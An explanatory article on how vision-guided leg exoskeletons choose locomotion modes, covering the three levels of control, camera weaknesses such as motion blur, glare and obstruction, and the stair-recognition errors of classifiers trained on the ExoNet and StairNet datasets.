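# Safe autonomy in vision-guided assistive exoskeletons

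## How an exoskeleton chooses its next movement

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to move or support the limbs. Leg exoskeletons have motors at the hips and knees, and sometimes at the ankles. They help people stand and walk after a spinal cord injury or a stroke, and researchers are also developing them for older people with weakened legs. Some experimental models carry a camera, and software labels the ground ahead as level floor, stairs or a ramp. The exoskeleton changes its movement to match the label, so a wrong label can make the wearer fall.

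Most of these machines are still in clinics. Wandercraft (2026), a French manufacturer, announced on 1 October that it had bought its American competitor Ekso Bionics. It said that more than 700 rehabilitation centres use the two companies' clinic devices, Atalante X and EksoNR. American and European clearances for the two devices cover stroke, spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis and acquired brain injury. Wearers use a smaller group of personal devices at home.

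A wrong movement matters more when the exoskeleton, rather than the wearer's own legs, holds the wearer up. A rigid exoskeleton for a paralysed person carries the body's weight through its frame, and its motors produce the whole step. An exosuit is softer and lighter, made of textiles and cables, and adds force but cannot hold anyone up. In the Myosuit, an exosuit from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, motors pull on cables that run behind the hip and in front of the knee. Its developer, Robert Riener, claims in NDTV's *Not Cyborgs Yet. AI Gives Humans Super Assist* that a person with severe muscle weakness can walk a few kilometres with it. That person still walks on their own legs and may be able to correct a badly timed pull, which a person with no control of their legs cannot do.

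The control software in medical exoskeletons typically plays back preset gaits, while in devices that assist healthy walkers it follows the movement the wearer has already begun, according to *Review of Vision-Based Environmental Perception for Lower-Limb Exoskeleton Robots* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2024).

### Three levels of control

When someone crossing a hallway in a rigid exoskeleton comes to a staircase, the movement has to change from walking to climbing. Most robotic legs divide the work of making that change among three levels of software, which *Environment Classification for Robotic Leg Prostheses and Exoskeletons* (Laschowski, McNally and colleagues, 2022) describes as follows.

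The high-level controller chooses the locomotion mode (the kind of movement the device produces), such as level walking, stair climbing or sitting down. In the hallway the mode is level walking, and at the stairs the controller has to switch to stair climbing.

The mid-level controller turns the mode into a path for each joint. It often divides each mode into its own set of stages, such as foot on the ground and leg in the air, and each stage has its own settings for how stiffly the joint holds its position. Climbing stairs requires lifting the knee higher than walking on level ground, so a change of mode changes the whole path.

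The low-level controller drives the motors along that path. Suppose the path calls for a knee bend of 60 degrees at some instant and the sensor in the joint reads 52. The error *e* is 8 degrees. A standard controller, known as PID (proportional, integral, derivative), computes the motor command *u* from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing:

*u* = *K*p · *e* + *K*i · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*d · d*e*/d*t*

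The three constants *K* set the weight of each term. The calculation repeats continually, and the knee closes in on its target.

This arithmetic doesn't test whether the target was right. If the high-level controller has chosen level walking at the bottom of a staircase, the exoskeleton will swing the user's foot into the first step even when its motors and sensors work well.

### Choosing the mode by hand

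On exoskeletons sold as medical devices, the wearer makes the high-level choice. One example is Lifeward's ReWalk 7, a personal exoskeleton for people with spinal cord injury that is cleared for use on stairs. The summary filed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Innolitics (2025) reproduces, lists its inputs as a control unit on the wrist, an optional one on the right crutch, and a tilt sensor that detects specific body movements.

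At the staircase, the wearer stops, selects stair mode on the wrist or the crutch, and climbs with a certified companion present. At the top, the wearer selects walking mode again. The crutch buttons let the wearer change modes without letting go of the crutch. When ReWalk 7 launched in the United States, Brusco (2025) reported that it also came with a smartwatch and a phone app for selecting modes.

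A button press clearly indicates what the wearer wants, and Laschowski and colleagues describe manual selection as highly accurate in that respect. They also call it slow, inconvenient and mentally demanding. As a doctoral student, Laschowski said in an undated article from the University of Waterloo that "you have to stop, take out your smartphone and select the desired mode."

Users also sometimes select the wrong mode. When the FDA (2023) cleared stair climbing for an earlier ReWalk, the evidence included a survey of 47 European users who had climbed or descended a total of 18,038 stairs. The company's customer database, which covered all its European users, recorded three stair-related adverse events between 2015 and May 2022. The company attributed them to wrong mode selection, failure to follow the instructions and a short handle at the top step, and concluded that the device was not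 at fault. That is a small number, but the database holds only the events that somebody reported. An automatic system would have to match this record before anyone could call it safer on stairs.

### Why motion and muscle sensors are late

Researchers have tried for years to eliminate the button for switching modes. They began by inferring the next mode from sensors already on the device or the body.

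Joint sensors measure the angle of the knee or hip, inertial sensors measure how a part of the body accelerates and turns, and force sensors measure the load between foot and ground. Two steps before a staircase, all these readings look like level walking because the wearer is still on level ground. They change when the wearer lifts a leg differently or the foot meets the step. A common method of prediction makes this problem worse when the mode is about to change, because the software bases its prediction of the next stride on the last few and so predicts that the mode will stay the same.

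Muscle sensors do slightly better because a muscle's electrical activity begins just before the limb moves. Electrodes on the skin can pick up this activity, a technique called electromyography (EMG). However, the signals differ from person to person, drift as the muscle tires or the skin changes, and mix with those of neighbouring muscles. A person whose injury has cut off voluntary control of the legs may have no useful signal there to measure.

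The weakness appears during transitions from one terrain to another. In a May 2024 *Science Robotics* paper arguing for the use of cameras, Gionfrida, Kim and colleagues report that the error rate with EMG alone is four times as high during transitions as during steady walking. Falls are also most likely to start at transitions, because on unchanging ground a wrong mode has usually been active long enough for someone to notice.

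### What a camera adds

A camera detects a staircase before the wearer reaches it. For example, at a walking speed of 0.4 metres per second, stairs two metres ahead are five seconds away, which gives the exoskeleton ample time to prepare to change modes or to ask the wearer about the change.

Gionfrida and colleagues outline a proposed automatic sequence for a device that assists walking. The camera detects a staircase in the wearer's path. Inertial sensors count heel strikes, and the software estimates which footfall will be the first on a raised step. The controller then adds torque to help lift the body, using EMG to fine-tune the timing.

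Other sensors can also detect terrain ahead. Laschowski and colleagues cite a leg-mounted radar that measured stair height to within 0.34 centimetres on average, from up to 6.25 metres away, and a waist-mounted laser rangefinder that classified terrain with 98.1% accuracy. But the laser measured only one distance at a time, and radar has trouble telling objects apart. A camera captures the whole scene, including obstacles at the side.

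Terrain information need not replace the body sensors. Early experiments in prosthetic legs used it to adjust the odds:

P(mode | sensors, terrain) ∝ P(sensors | mode) × P(mode | terrain)

The controller multiplies how well each mode fits the body sensor readings by how likely that mode is on the terrain ahead. In a hypothetical example, the readings fit level walking at 0.5 and stair climbing at 0.4, so the sensors alone favour walking. If stairs ahead make climbing four times as likely as walking, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for walking and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for climbing, so the controller chooses climbing. In the experiments that Laschowski and colleagues review, adjusting for terrain raised accuracy from 90.6% to 95.5%, which removes about half the errors. The method also tolerated imperfect terrain estimates, because it relied mainly on the body sensors.

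When the wearer is paralysed, the exoskeleton has to place the foot, so it must measure the height and depth of a step as well as recognise stairs. Wang and colleagues point out that neither a control panel nor muscle signals can supply those measurements accurately. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view, can in principle do so. Even if the exoskeleton correctly recognises stairs, an error of a few centimetres in the measured step height might cause the toe to catch.

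### Labels, scores and two kinds of error

Environment recognition software labels the terrain ahead from camera or depth images. It usually relies on an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from many thousands of hand-labelled pictures. The ExoNet collection, from Laschowski's group, is the best known source of such pictures for walking.

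The network computes a raw number *z* for each label and converts these into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of label *i* = exp(*z*i) / Σ exp(*z*j)

Raw numbers of 3, 1 and 0 for stairs, level ground and ramp become scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software normally reports the label with the highest score, here stairs. The 0.84 is an 84% chance of stairs only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 84 of every 100 pictures with that score show stairs. The scores add up to 1 whatever is in front of the camera, and an escalator will get a label from the list even if "escalator" is not on it.

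A misclassification is a wrong label. Developers count misclassifications by running the classifier on pictures whose content they know and setting out the results in a confusion matrix. The matrix below uses invented figures for 1,000 pictures.

| What is really ahead | Label: stairs | Label: level ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Level ground | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

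The 10 missed staircases are false negatives, and the 30 reports of stairs on flat ground are false positives. Recall, the share of real staircases that the classifier found, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision, the share of its stair reports that were correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%.

The overall accuracy of 96% is a poor guide here because level ground is so common. A program that labeled every picture "level ground" would be 90% accurate but would never detect a staircase.

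Developers can trade one error for the other. If the software reports stairs only when the score is very high, false positives fall and false negatives rise. In the invented example, false positives might fall from 30 to 5 while false negatives rise from 10 to 25. Which setting is safer depends on what the exoskeleton does next in each case, so developers can't determine it from the pictures alone.

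Published results often combine the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 82% for the table above. In *Exoskeleton locomotion mode prediction in construction using GPT-4o*, Ahmadi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used this score to compare three models that predicted a builder's next movement from smart-glasses images and spoken commands. A model trained for the task reached 90.05%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model without that training, came close at 87.87%. Both figures are for construction work, though, and a score near 90% still leaves many wrong predictions for anyone who depends on the device to stay upright.

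### The case for automation, and the worry

Walking in an exoskeleton already takes concentration, and a system that prepared for stairs by itself would save the wearer from stopping to use a menu. In November 2023, ReWalk Robotics announced a prototype that reacts to changes in terrain, and said that one of its aims was to reduce the wearer's mental load.

Describing the Waterloo team's goal, Laschowski said, "Our control approach wouldn't necessarily require human thought," and compared it to a self-driving car. This autonomy also raises safety concerns. Laschowski and colleagues warn that a wrong or late decision could make the wearer lose their balance, especially on stairs, and Gionfrida and colleagues note that an object blocking the camera could lead to a misclassification and an injury.

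An exoskeleton must also infer what its wearer intends, and better images will not remove that difficulty. An image of a staircase gives little indication of whether the wearer means to climb it, walk past it or stop at the bottom to talk to someone. Riener, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *Quest to regain movement, one robot at a time*, described understanding the disabled person's intention as the central problem of his field, ahead of the mechanics. Gionfrida and colleagues expect the eventual solution to be shared control, in which the machine handles part of the task and the wearer handles the rest. That seems a more realistic aim than full autonomy for people who cannot catch themselves if they start to fall.

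### Cameras on devices now on sale

Judging by the controls that manufacturers and regulators list, no medical exoskeleton on sale as of October 2026 appears to use a camera to choose its movements. ReWalk 7 has no camera among its inputs, and Lifeward's *For Clinicians* says it provides "user-initiated mobility" through motion sensors and a computer-based control system. Wandercraft (2026) announced FDA clearance in August for Eve, a self-balancing home device whose wearer must be able to operate a remote. The inference is weaker for the clinic machines, Atalante X and EksoNR. Some research close to the industry does use cameras. In *A Framework for Safe and Natural Mobility in Lower Limb Exoskeletons*, Curtis, Shakour and colleagues, whose project includes Lifeward staff, use a stereo camera to detect stairs.

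Consumer products are arriving sooner. In January 2026 the Chinese company VIGX announced the π6, a device of about two kilograms for hikers and walkers. It has two cameras, recognises slopes and adjusts its power in as little as 30 milliseconds, according to VIGX's *An Iron Man suit in Your Pocket?* (2026). The more expensive Pro and Ultra versions have the terrain camera but the Base version does not, according to Wareable's *New wearable robotics line uses camera-based terrain prediction to assist hikers*. The launch was due in June, but the company's exhibitor entry, IFA Berlin's *VIGX*, later listed it for the second half of the year.

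VIGX's 30-millisecond figure measures how quickly the exoskeleton responds, not whether it is responding to the correct label. The company claims to have tripled recognition accuracy but does not give the starting figure. The π6 adds at most 16 newton-metres of torque to the legs of someone who can already walk, so a mistake on a slope would probably cause an awkward push. A good record among hikers would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same camera would serve a wearer whose legs cannot respond.

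## How motion blur, glare and obstruction spoil the camera image

A terrain classifier works only from what the camera records. As the wearer walks, the camera turns and jolts with every step, the light changes from room to room, and arms or passers-by block the view. Any of these can remove a stair edge from the image.

### Motion blur

A camera forms each picture from the light that reaches its sensor during the exposure time, usually a small fraction of a second. If the camera turns during that time, every point in the scene moves across the sensor and leaves a streak. For small rotations the length of the streak is roughly

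blur in pixels ≈ *f* × *ω* × *t*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *ω* the rotation speed in radians per second and *t* the exposure time in seconds. The focal length in pixels follows from the width of the picture and the angle it covers. For a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 65°, it is 640 / tan 32.5°, or about 1,005 pixels.

If the wearer's trunk tips forward at 60° per second (1.05 radians per second) during an exposure of 1/60 of a second, the streak is about 17.5 pixels long. Classifiers usually work on smaller pictures, and if the software crops the image to a square 720 pixels wide and shrinks it to 224, the streak shrinks to about 5 pixels. With an exposure of 1/500 of a second, the streak is 2 pixels long before shrinking.

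Whether 5 pixels matter depends on how large the stairs appear. Dividing the blur by the height of a step in the picture gives

blur ÷ step height ≈ *ω* × *t* × *d* / *h*

where *d* is the distance to the step and *h* its real height. The focal length has dropped out, so neither a sharper sensor nor a wider lens improves this ratio. For a 17-centimetre step two metres away, the trunk example gives about 0.2, which softens the edges but leaves the step recognisable. As the ratio approaches 1, light treads and dark risers smear into an even grey. Tipping forward or back does the most harm because it smears the picture across the stair edges. Turning left or right smears it along them.

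Legs turn much faster than the trunk. In *Exosense*, Wang, Mattamala and colleagues (2024) strapped a set of cameras to a person's thigh and recorded a peak rotation speed of 4.4 radians per second on a slow walk that included a small staircase, and 5.0 radians per second on a second walk with abrupt changes of rotation. The table applies those speeds to the example camera, which differs from theirs.

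| Rotation speed | Blur at 1/60 s | After shrinking | Share of step height at 2 m | Blur at 1/500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk example, 60° per second | 17.5 px | 5 px | 0.2 | 2 px |
| Thigh peak, about 250° per second | 74 px | 23 px | 0.9 | 9 px |
| Thigh peak, about 290° per second | 84 px | 26 px | 1.0 | 10 px |

With an exposure of 1/60 of a second, an image from a thigh-mounted camera moving at its peak speed would be too blurred to show the step at all. Most frames in a stride would be sharper because the camera would be moving more slowly.

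Walking forward also causes blur, of at most *f* × speed × *t* / *d*. At 0.4 metres per second and a distance of two metres, this adds no more than about 3 pixels in the trunk example, so rotation is the main cause unless the camera is very close to the ground. Many phone cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the picture row by row and bends straight edges when the camera turns. Exosense used global-shutter cameras, which prevent this bending by exposing all rows together but do not prevent blur.

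### Too much light and too little

Each pixel on the sensor collects charge in proportion to the light that falls on it until it is full, or saturated. In an ordinary 8-bit image, a saturated pixel reads 255, the maximum. If the top of a step would have read 600 and its vertical face 400, both read 255 and the edge between them disappears. Later processing cannot restore the edge because the two surfaces now have the same value.

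Automatic exposure is meant to prevent this. The camera measures the brightness of recent frames and lengthens or shortens the next exposure, usually over several frames to avoid flicker. Sunlight can be hundreds of times brighter than a dark hall, so the first frames may be almost white when a wearer walks outside. If the camera takes half a second to adjust, a wearer walking at 0.4 metres per second covers 20 centimetres before it finishes.

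This can be dangerous because many buildings have steps directly outside the door. While the wearer is in the hall, the camera sets its exposure for the hall, so the bright doorway saturates. After the wearer crosses the threshold, the picture stays white until the exposure settles. The steps may therefore be missing from the picture for the whole approach. Glare on a wet or polished floor is a smaller version of the problem, since darkening the picture enough to recover the bright patch makes everything around it too dark.

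A short exposure reduces both blur and saturation, but it makes the picture noisy in dim light. Going from 1/60 to 1/500 of a second cuts the light by a factor of about eight. Because light arrives as separate photons, a pixel that collects *N* of them on average varies by about √*N* from frame to frame. A pixel that collects 900 photons at 1/60 varies by 30, or 3%. At 1/500 it collects 108 and varies by about 10, or nearly 10%. On a dim staircase where tread and riser differ in brightness by only 10%, the noise at the shorter exposure is about as large as that difference, and amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise.

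Walter, Penzlin and Elkmann reported that motion blur was a particular problem for mobile robots in low light and with high-resolution sensors. Low light requires a longer exposure, and a finer sensor spreads the same movement over more pixels. A larger lens or a lamp would help, but the lens would add bulk and the lamp would use battery power.

### Obstruction and the choice of mounting position

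An object close to the lens hides a large part of the scene. In the example camera, a forearm 8 centimetres thick and 30 centimetres away covers about 270 pixels, more than a third of the 720-pixel square's width. A crutch 2.5 centimetres thick and 40 centimetres away covers about 60 pixels. A walking frame is always in front of the wearer, and a classifier might mistake its crossbars for the edges of stairs.

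How much an obstruction matters depends on where the camera sits. *Environmental Context Prediction for Lower Limb Prostheses With Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhong, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared a camera in a pair of glasses with one on the shin. As participants walked around a university campus, the software predicted which of six terrains, including stairs up and stairs down, they would step on next. About half of the test videos came from busy hours, when passers-by appeared in 53% of the frames from the glasses, compared with 5% at other times. In one comparison, for terrain one second ahead, the crowds reduced accuracy from 90% to 85% for the glasses and from 85% to 84% for the shin camera, which mostly recorded the ground. The study does not report a test with the wearer's own crutches or walking frame, which would be much closer to the lens than passers-by.

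A camera on the head follows the wearer's gaze and covers terrain further ahead. In the same study, the glasses did best at predicting one to two seconds ahead, with up to 91.3% accuracy. Their accuracy also varied more, which Zhong and colleagues attributed to head movements, and they hardly captured stairs leading down. The shin camera was better for the ground immediately ahead, but it often captured only a single step or part of a staircase.

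Mounting the camera on the chest is a compromise. In *ExoNet Database*, Laschowski, McNally and colleagues (2020) explained that they collected their walking images with a phone on the chest because the video is steadier than from a limb, and trousers or a long dress do not cover the lens. The phone sat about 1.3 metres above the ground and captured the area one to five metres ahead. In their 2024 review, Wang and colleagues also prefer the chest or waist for leg exoskeletons, because the view is stable and points in the direction of travel. However, a 2026 review, *Intelligent prosthetic hips and knees*, criticises waist and chest sensors as less comfortable and harder to build into the device, and adds that a broader view brings in more irrelevant detail. A coat fastened over a chest camera would also block its whole view.

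The warning time from a chest camera varies even when nothing blocks its view. Sarkar, Bachhar and Arora (2026), in *Tread*, tilted a phone on the breastbone so that it covered both the near ground and the terrain ahead. The software recognised new terrain an average of 1.46 seconds before the walker's movement changed, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second. The researchers attribute the variation to the angle of approach and to when the stairs came to dominate the picture.

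Cameras can also be mounted on the frame of a rigid exoskeleton. The Exosense team chose the thigh, where the rest of the wearer's body does not block the view, even though the camera rotates faster there. They found that a wide view was essential for tracking the camera's position. Tracking failed completely with two narrow-view cameras, but with three wide-angle cameras, one of them facing sideways, the error was about 11 centimetres per metre travelled. The extra camera also helped when nothing recognisable was in front of the device. The test did not measure how well such cameras would identify stairs.

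### Where depth cameras fail

The depth cameras that could measure steps for a paralysed wearer come in three common types, which fail in different conditions.

A stereo camera compares two pictures taken a short distance apart. The software finds the same point in both and calculates its distance from the shift between them. The error in distance is roughly

error ≈ *d*² × *e* / (*f* × *b*)

where *e* is the matching error in pixels and *b* the gap between the lenses. With the example focal length, a 5-centimetre gap and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 2 centimetres at two metres and 8 centimetres at four. If blur raises the matching error to one pixel, the result at two metres is also wrong by 8 centimetres. On a plain floor the software may find no points to match at all.

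A structured-light camera projects a pattern of infrared light and measures how the scene distorts it. Sunlight also contains infrared light and can obscure the pattern, while a smooth, shiny surface reflects the pattern away from the sensor.

A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to reach a surface and return. One centimetre of distance corresponds to 67 trillionths of a second, so small disturbances affect the measurement. Light that bounces off a wall and then a polished floor travels further than light that returns directly, so the floor can appear lower than it is. Glass lets most of the light through, so the camera may measure the room behind a glass door and miss the door.

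Laschowski's team chose ordinary colour images for ExoNet partly because depth measurements get worse in sunlight and with distance. Most of the depth systems they reviewed had been tested only indoors, and several had a range of one to two metres. At 0.4 metres per second, a one-metre range gives two and a half seconds of warning.

Cameras on an exoskeleton can map indoor spaces accurately. In Exosense, Wang and colleagues attached two depth cameras to a Wandercraft exoskeleton carrying a dummy, and built maps of an office and laboratory with an average error of under one centimetre. Where maps of the same room overlapped, the software took the median height at each point, so a few bad readings had little effect. The software processed the recordings afterwards on a laptop, and the maps did not guide the exoskeleton's steps.

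### How much accuracy is lost

There is little direct evidence on blur, and the closest measurement comes from Zhong's shin camera. The researchers trained and tested the software on two frames per step, taken either mid-stance, when the foot is on the ground and the leg is almost still, or early in the swing, when the leg is moving fast. Accuracy was about 5% to 8% better with the mid-stance frames. Blur explains only part of the difference, because the early-swing frames also tended not to show terrain further ahead.

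Shrinking a picture removes fine detail much as blur does, so tests of picture size give some indication of how blur affects recognition. In *Evaluation of Embedded Platforms for Lower Limb Prosthesis with Visual Sensing Capabilities*, da Silva, Starliper and colleagues (2020) tested how well software could tell apart six surfaces, such as asphalt, carpet and grass. It labelled about 90% of the pictures correctly at 512 pixels square, 86% at 256 and 80% at 128. These figures reflect favourable conditions, because the researchers had removed blurred pictures from the collection and it contained no stairs.

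Some tasks need little image detail. In *Wearable environmental sensing to forecast how legged systems will interact with upcoming terrain*, Murray, Tung and Nuckols (2026) shrank the images from a shin camera to 50 by 25 pixels, which also shortens any streak about 26-fold. The software used these images to forecast where along the foot the pressure would fall on the first step of a staircase. A tenth of a second before contact, the average error was 27 millimetres. Swinging the foot faster did not increase the error. But the eight participants were healthy, each had an individually trained model, and all climbed the same staircase. The software also did not have to detect whether a staircase was present.

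The evidence on brightness is weaker still. *Level-Ground and Stair Adaptation for Hip Exoskeletons Based on Continuous Locomotion Mode*, a 2025 study, lists changes in ambient light and a blocked line of sight among the weaknesses of its camera system. Sarkar's team reports 96.3% accuracy on level ground and stairs. More than half of their pictures came from ExoNet, which covers different seasons and times of day. That variety probably helps, but we can't tell from a single average how many of the errors occurred in poor light.

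A controlled test would blur or darken a set of exoskeleton pictures by known amounts and classify them again, but no such test appears to have been published. The method is well established in general image recognition. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, including motion blur and changed brightness, to everyday photographs at five strengths. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) describes a similar test on a mobile robot. Artificial blur made the robot's obstacle detection worse, though it remained comparable with other methods, and a computer mouse close to the robot stayed detectable at every strength of blur. The table above suggests that a realistic range to try for an exoskeleton is streaks of about 5 to 26 pixels in a 224-pixel picture.

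### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce motion blur is to take the picture when the camera is nearly still. While the foot is on the ground, its acceleration is almost constant, so an inertial sensor can trigger the camera then. Da Silva and colleagues compared acceleration with image sharpness and found that the sharpest pictures came from this resting phase. Zhong's software estimated the right moment from the average length of the last five strides. Using two mid-stance frames per step instead of all ten cut computation by 80% and lowered accuracy by 1% to 6%.

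Taking pictures only once per step saves computation, but that matters less than it did. The processor in da Silva's test handled fewer than five pictures per second at 512 pixels square, while Sarkar's 2026 system classifies a smaller picture in about 14 milliseconds. A system that takes its pictures once per step must still wait a whole step to correct a mistake. Using earlier strides to time the pictures also assumes regular walking, which is least likely in the last steps before a staircase. A rigid exoskeleton has an advantage here because its own controller determines when each foot should land.

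Software can also check each frame and reject the bad ones. One method measures sharpness from the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, but a plain floor has few edges, so even a perfect picture of it may fail the check. Walter's team avoided this problem by estimating the blur in each frame from an inertial sensor. For overexposure, the software can count the pixels at the maximum reading. None of these checks will detect an obstruction, such as a sleeve, if the picture is sharp and well lit. Each rejected frame also leaves a gap, and after several in a row the controller needs a rule for abstention, which leaves the choice to the wearer or to a default mode.

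Other remedies change the hardware. Guzman, Fallon and Howe (*Integrating Computer Vision and Dynamic Control for Environmental Perception and Navigation*) built a motorised chest mount that keeps the important terrain centred in the picture, and report 83% accuracy for it. The motor adds weight and another part that can fail. A high-dynamic-range camera combines a short exposure for the bright areas with a long one for the dark areas. If it takes the two exposures one after the other, the camera moves between them and the stair edges may appear twice.

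An event camera doesn't take whole pictures at all. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal when its brightness *I* has changed by a set proportion since its last signal:

|log *I*(now) − log *I*(last signal)| > *C*

An event camera's pixels can work in both a dark hall and sunlight because the threshold *C* applies to the proportional change in brightness. There is also no long exposure that could blur the image. Gionfrida and colleagues recommend event cameras for wearable robots because they update quickly while sending little data. But a classifier trained on ordinary pictures cannot use their signals directly, and datasets such as ExoNet contain no event-camera signals to train on. An event camera also produces almost no signals when it is still and facing an unchanging staircase.

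Developers can train the classifier on pictures that they have blurred, darkened or partly covered. This needs no new hardware and teaches the classifier to use whatever detail survives. But artificial blur is usually the same across the picture, whereas real blur varies with distance and often comes with noise. Training also cannot recover a stair edge that saturation has erased.

Zhong's results suggest a limit to all of these remedies. The software separately estimated its uncertainty due to poor images and its uncertainty due to scenes its training had not covered. The second estimate predicted errors better, so removing every blurred or overexposed frame would probably have left many of the errors.

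## What the classifier gets wrong

A classifier can mislabel even sharp, well-lit pictures. Its mistakes depend largely on the training pictures and list of labels its developers gave it. The ExoNet dataset, released in 2020, has 12 labels, and the best early network labelled about 73% of its test pictures correctly. StairNet, a later dataset, sorts about 515,000 of the same pictures into four new classes. Its first network scored 98.4%, and much of that improvement came from the change in labels.

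### ExoNet's twelve labels

Before ExoNet, research groups collected their own images, and some reported high accuracy on small datasets. *StairNet* (Kurbis, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2024) lists one system with 98.8% accuracy on 170 images and another with 99.6% on 7,284. Because most of the images were private, nobody could compare the systems fairly.

Laschowski and colleagues built ExoNet as a shared test. One man recorded more than 52 hours of video without filming the same place twice, and the team labelled five frames from each second. The labels depend on what an exoskeleton would do, so grass and pavement both count as level ground. Some labels describe a steady scene, in which the wearer would stay in the same locomotion mode, and others describe a transition, such as level ground with stairs beyond it.

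The table gives the size of each class, the accuracy of the best network and whether StairNet kept the class.

| What the picture shows | Images | Labelled correctly | Kept in StairNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground with a door or wall | 379,199 | 86.5% | Yes |
| Level ground with people, cars, bins or other objects | 153,263 | 47.5% | No |
| Level ground with seats | 119,515 | 72.7% | No |
| Level ground only | 77,576 | 79.9% | Yes |
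| Door or wall only | 36,710 | 72.1% | No |
| Upward stairs with a door or wall | 31,628 | 69.0% | Yes |
| Downward stairs, then level ground | 28,677 | 78.8% | No |
| Level ground, then upward stairs | 26,067 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Level ground, then downward stairs | 22,607 | 53.3% | No |
| Door or wall with something else | 19,150 | 43.2% | No |
| Upward stairs only | 17,358 | 62.1% | Yes |
| Upward stairs, then level ground | 11,040 | 77.9% | Yes |

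In 2022 Laschowski and colleagues trained 13 different networks on these pictures. The best, EfficientNetB0, correctly labelled 73.2% of the test pictures (47,265 of 64,568), and the worst 69.2%. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Since all 13 scored within four percentage points of each other, the main difficulty probably lies in the pictures or the labels.

Many of the errors would have made no difference to an exoskeleton. The best network labelled 33.9% of the pictures showing only upward stairs as upward stairs with a door or wall, and the device would climb in either case. Errors at the approach to a staircase are more serious. The network labelled 43.6% of the approaches to upward stairs and 37.2% of the approaches to downward stairs as some kind of level ground without stairs.

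Overlapping labels explain some of the classifier's errors. For example, a hall with a wall on one side and a staircase at the far end fits two of the labels. The rule was to choose the staircase label once the staircase was "approximately" in view, which Laschowski's team call relatively subjective. A single researcher did the labelling, and the team found it hard to pick the exact frame for the change consistently.

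Class imbalance, the unequal number of pictures per label, adds to the problem. ExoNet has about 14.5 pictures of level ground with a wall for every picture of an approach to upward stairs. If a picture's visible features fit both labels equally well, a network trained on those proportions should give the wall label a score of about 14.5 / 15.5, or 0.94. But rarity is not the whole explanation, because the network correctly labelled 77.9% of the pictures in ExoNet's smallest class, the top of an upward staircase.

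### Why clearer boundaries raised the scores

StairNet sorts pictures from six of ExoNet's classes into four: level ground, approach to upward stairs, upward stairs, and end of upward stairs. Kurbis and colleagues replaced the approximate rule with one that a labeller can check in the picture. An approach must show a bottom step or landing that looks about 1.5 times as large as the other steps. The end of the stairs must show the horizontal face of the last step and a top landing that is larger by the same factor. If neither the top nor the bottom surface stands out, the label is upward stairs. The team went through the pictures three times.

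A consistent labelling rule helps during training because the network no longer receives different labels for almost identical pictures. It also makes the test fairer. If a tenth of the pictures lie on a boundary and the labeller picks one of two labels for each at random, even an ideal classifier will match only half of those labels on average, which limits its expected score to 95%.

The effect on the scores was large. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, scored 72.9% with ExoNet's 12 labels, and a version of the same design scored 98.4% with StairNet's four. Dropping the other six classes cannot explain the jump, because accuracy with ExoNet's labels was only 70.8% when Kurbis and colleagues counted just the classes for level ground and upward stairs.

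Besides making boundaries clearer, StairNet merged labels that an exoskeleton does not need to distinguish, such as stairs with and without a wall. The team also removed pictures with large obstructions, which makes the test easier without improving the classifier. Frames from the same videos appeared in both the training and test sets, and a retest without this overlap gave 97.2%.

### Transitions still score lowest

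StairNet's first network did much better on steady scenes than on transitions. The last column gives the estimated number of errors for each class in the 36,085 test pictures, based on that class's share of the dataset.

| StairNet class | Share of images | Accuracy | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level ground | 86% | 99.0% | 310 |
| Approach to upward stairs | 3.1% | 91.7% | 90 |
| Upward stairs | 9% | 96.9% | 100 |
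| End of upward stairs | 1.8% | 90.5% | 60 |

The two transition classes make up about 5% of the images but roughly a quarter of the errors. They hardly affect the overall score, yet they show the places where the exoskeleton has to change what it is doing.

Kurbis and colleagues attribute the low transition scores to the small number of examples, but the geometry probably contributes too. As a wearer walks towards a staircase, the floor fills less of the picture, and the ratio of its size to that of the steps falls gradually past 1.5. At 0.4 metres per second and five frames a second, the camera moves only 8 centimetres between frames, so the last "approach" picture and the first "stairs" picture look almost the same.

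The end of a staircase is difficult for another reason. A camera 1.3 metres above the wearer's feet cannot show the surface of a landing that is higher than the camera. With 17-centimetre steps, the surface stays out of sight until the wearer is within seven steps of the top, and it first appears as a thin strip.

The class accuracies also count every misclassified picture equally, although the errors have different consequences. If the network labels an approach to a staircase as level ground, it has missed the staircase, whereas if it labels the approach as stairs, the device might begin to climb too early.

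A later StairNet model, trained partly on unlabelled images, raised overall accuracy to 98.8%, but its accuracy on approaches was slightly lower than before, at 90.6%. At the end of the stairs, it was 90.4%.

### Tiles, planks and sideways views

*StairNet* (Kurbis, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, describes the kinds of picture that the first network mislabelled. Strong horizontal lines near the top of a level-ground picture led to the label "approach to stairs". Lines throughout the picture, such as those of brick flooring or tiles, led to the label "stairs".

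These errors suggest that the network relies heavily on parallel lines. The edges of a staircase and the joints of a tiled floor both form a stack of roughly horizontal lines across the picture. The position of the lines also fits this explanation, since a distant staircase appears in the upper part of the picture with plain floor below it.

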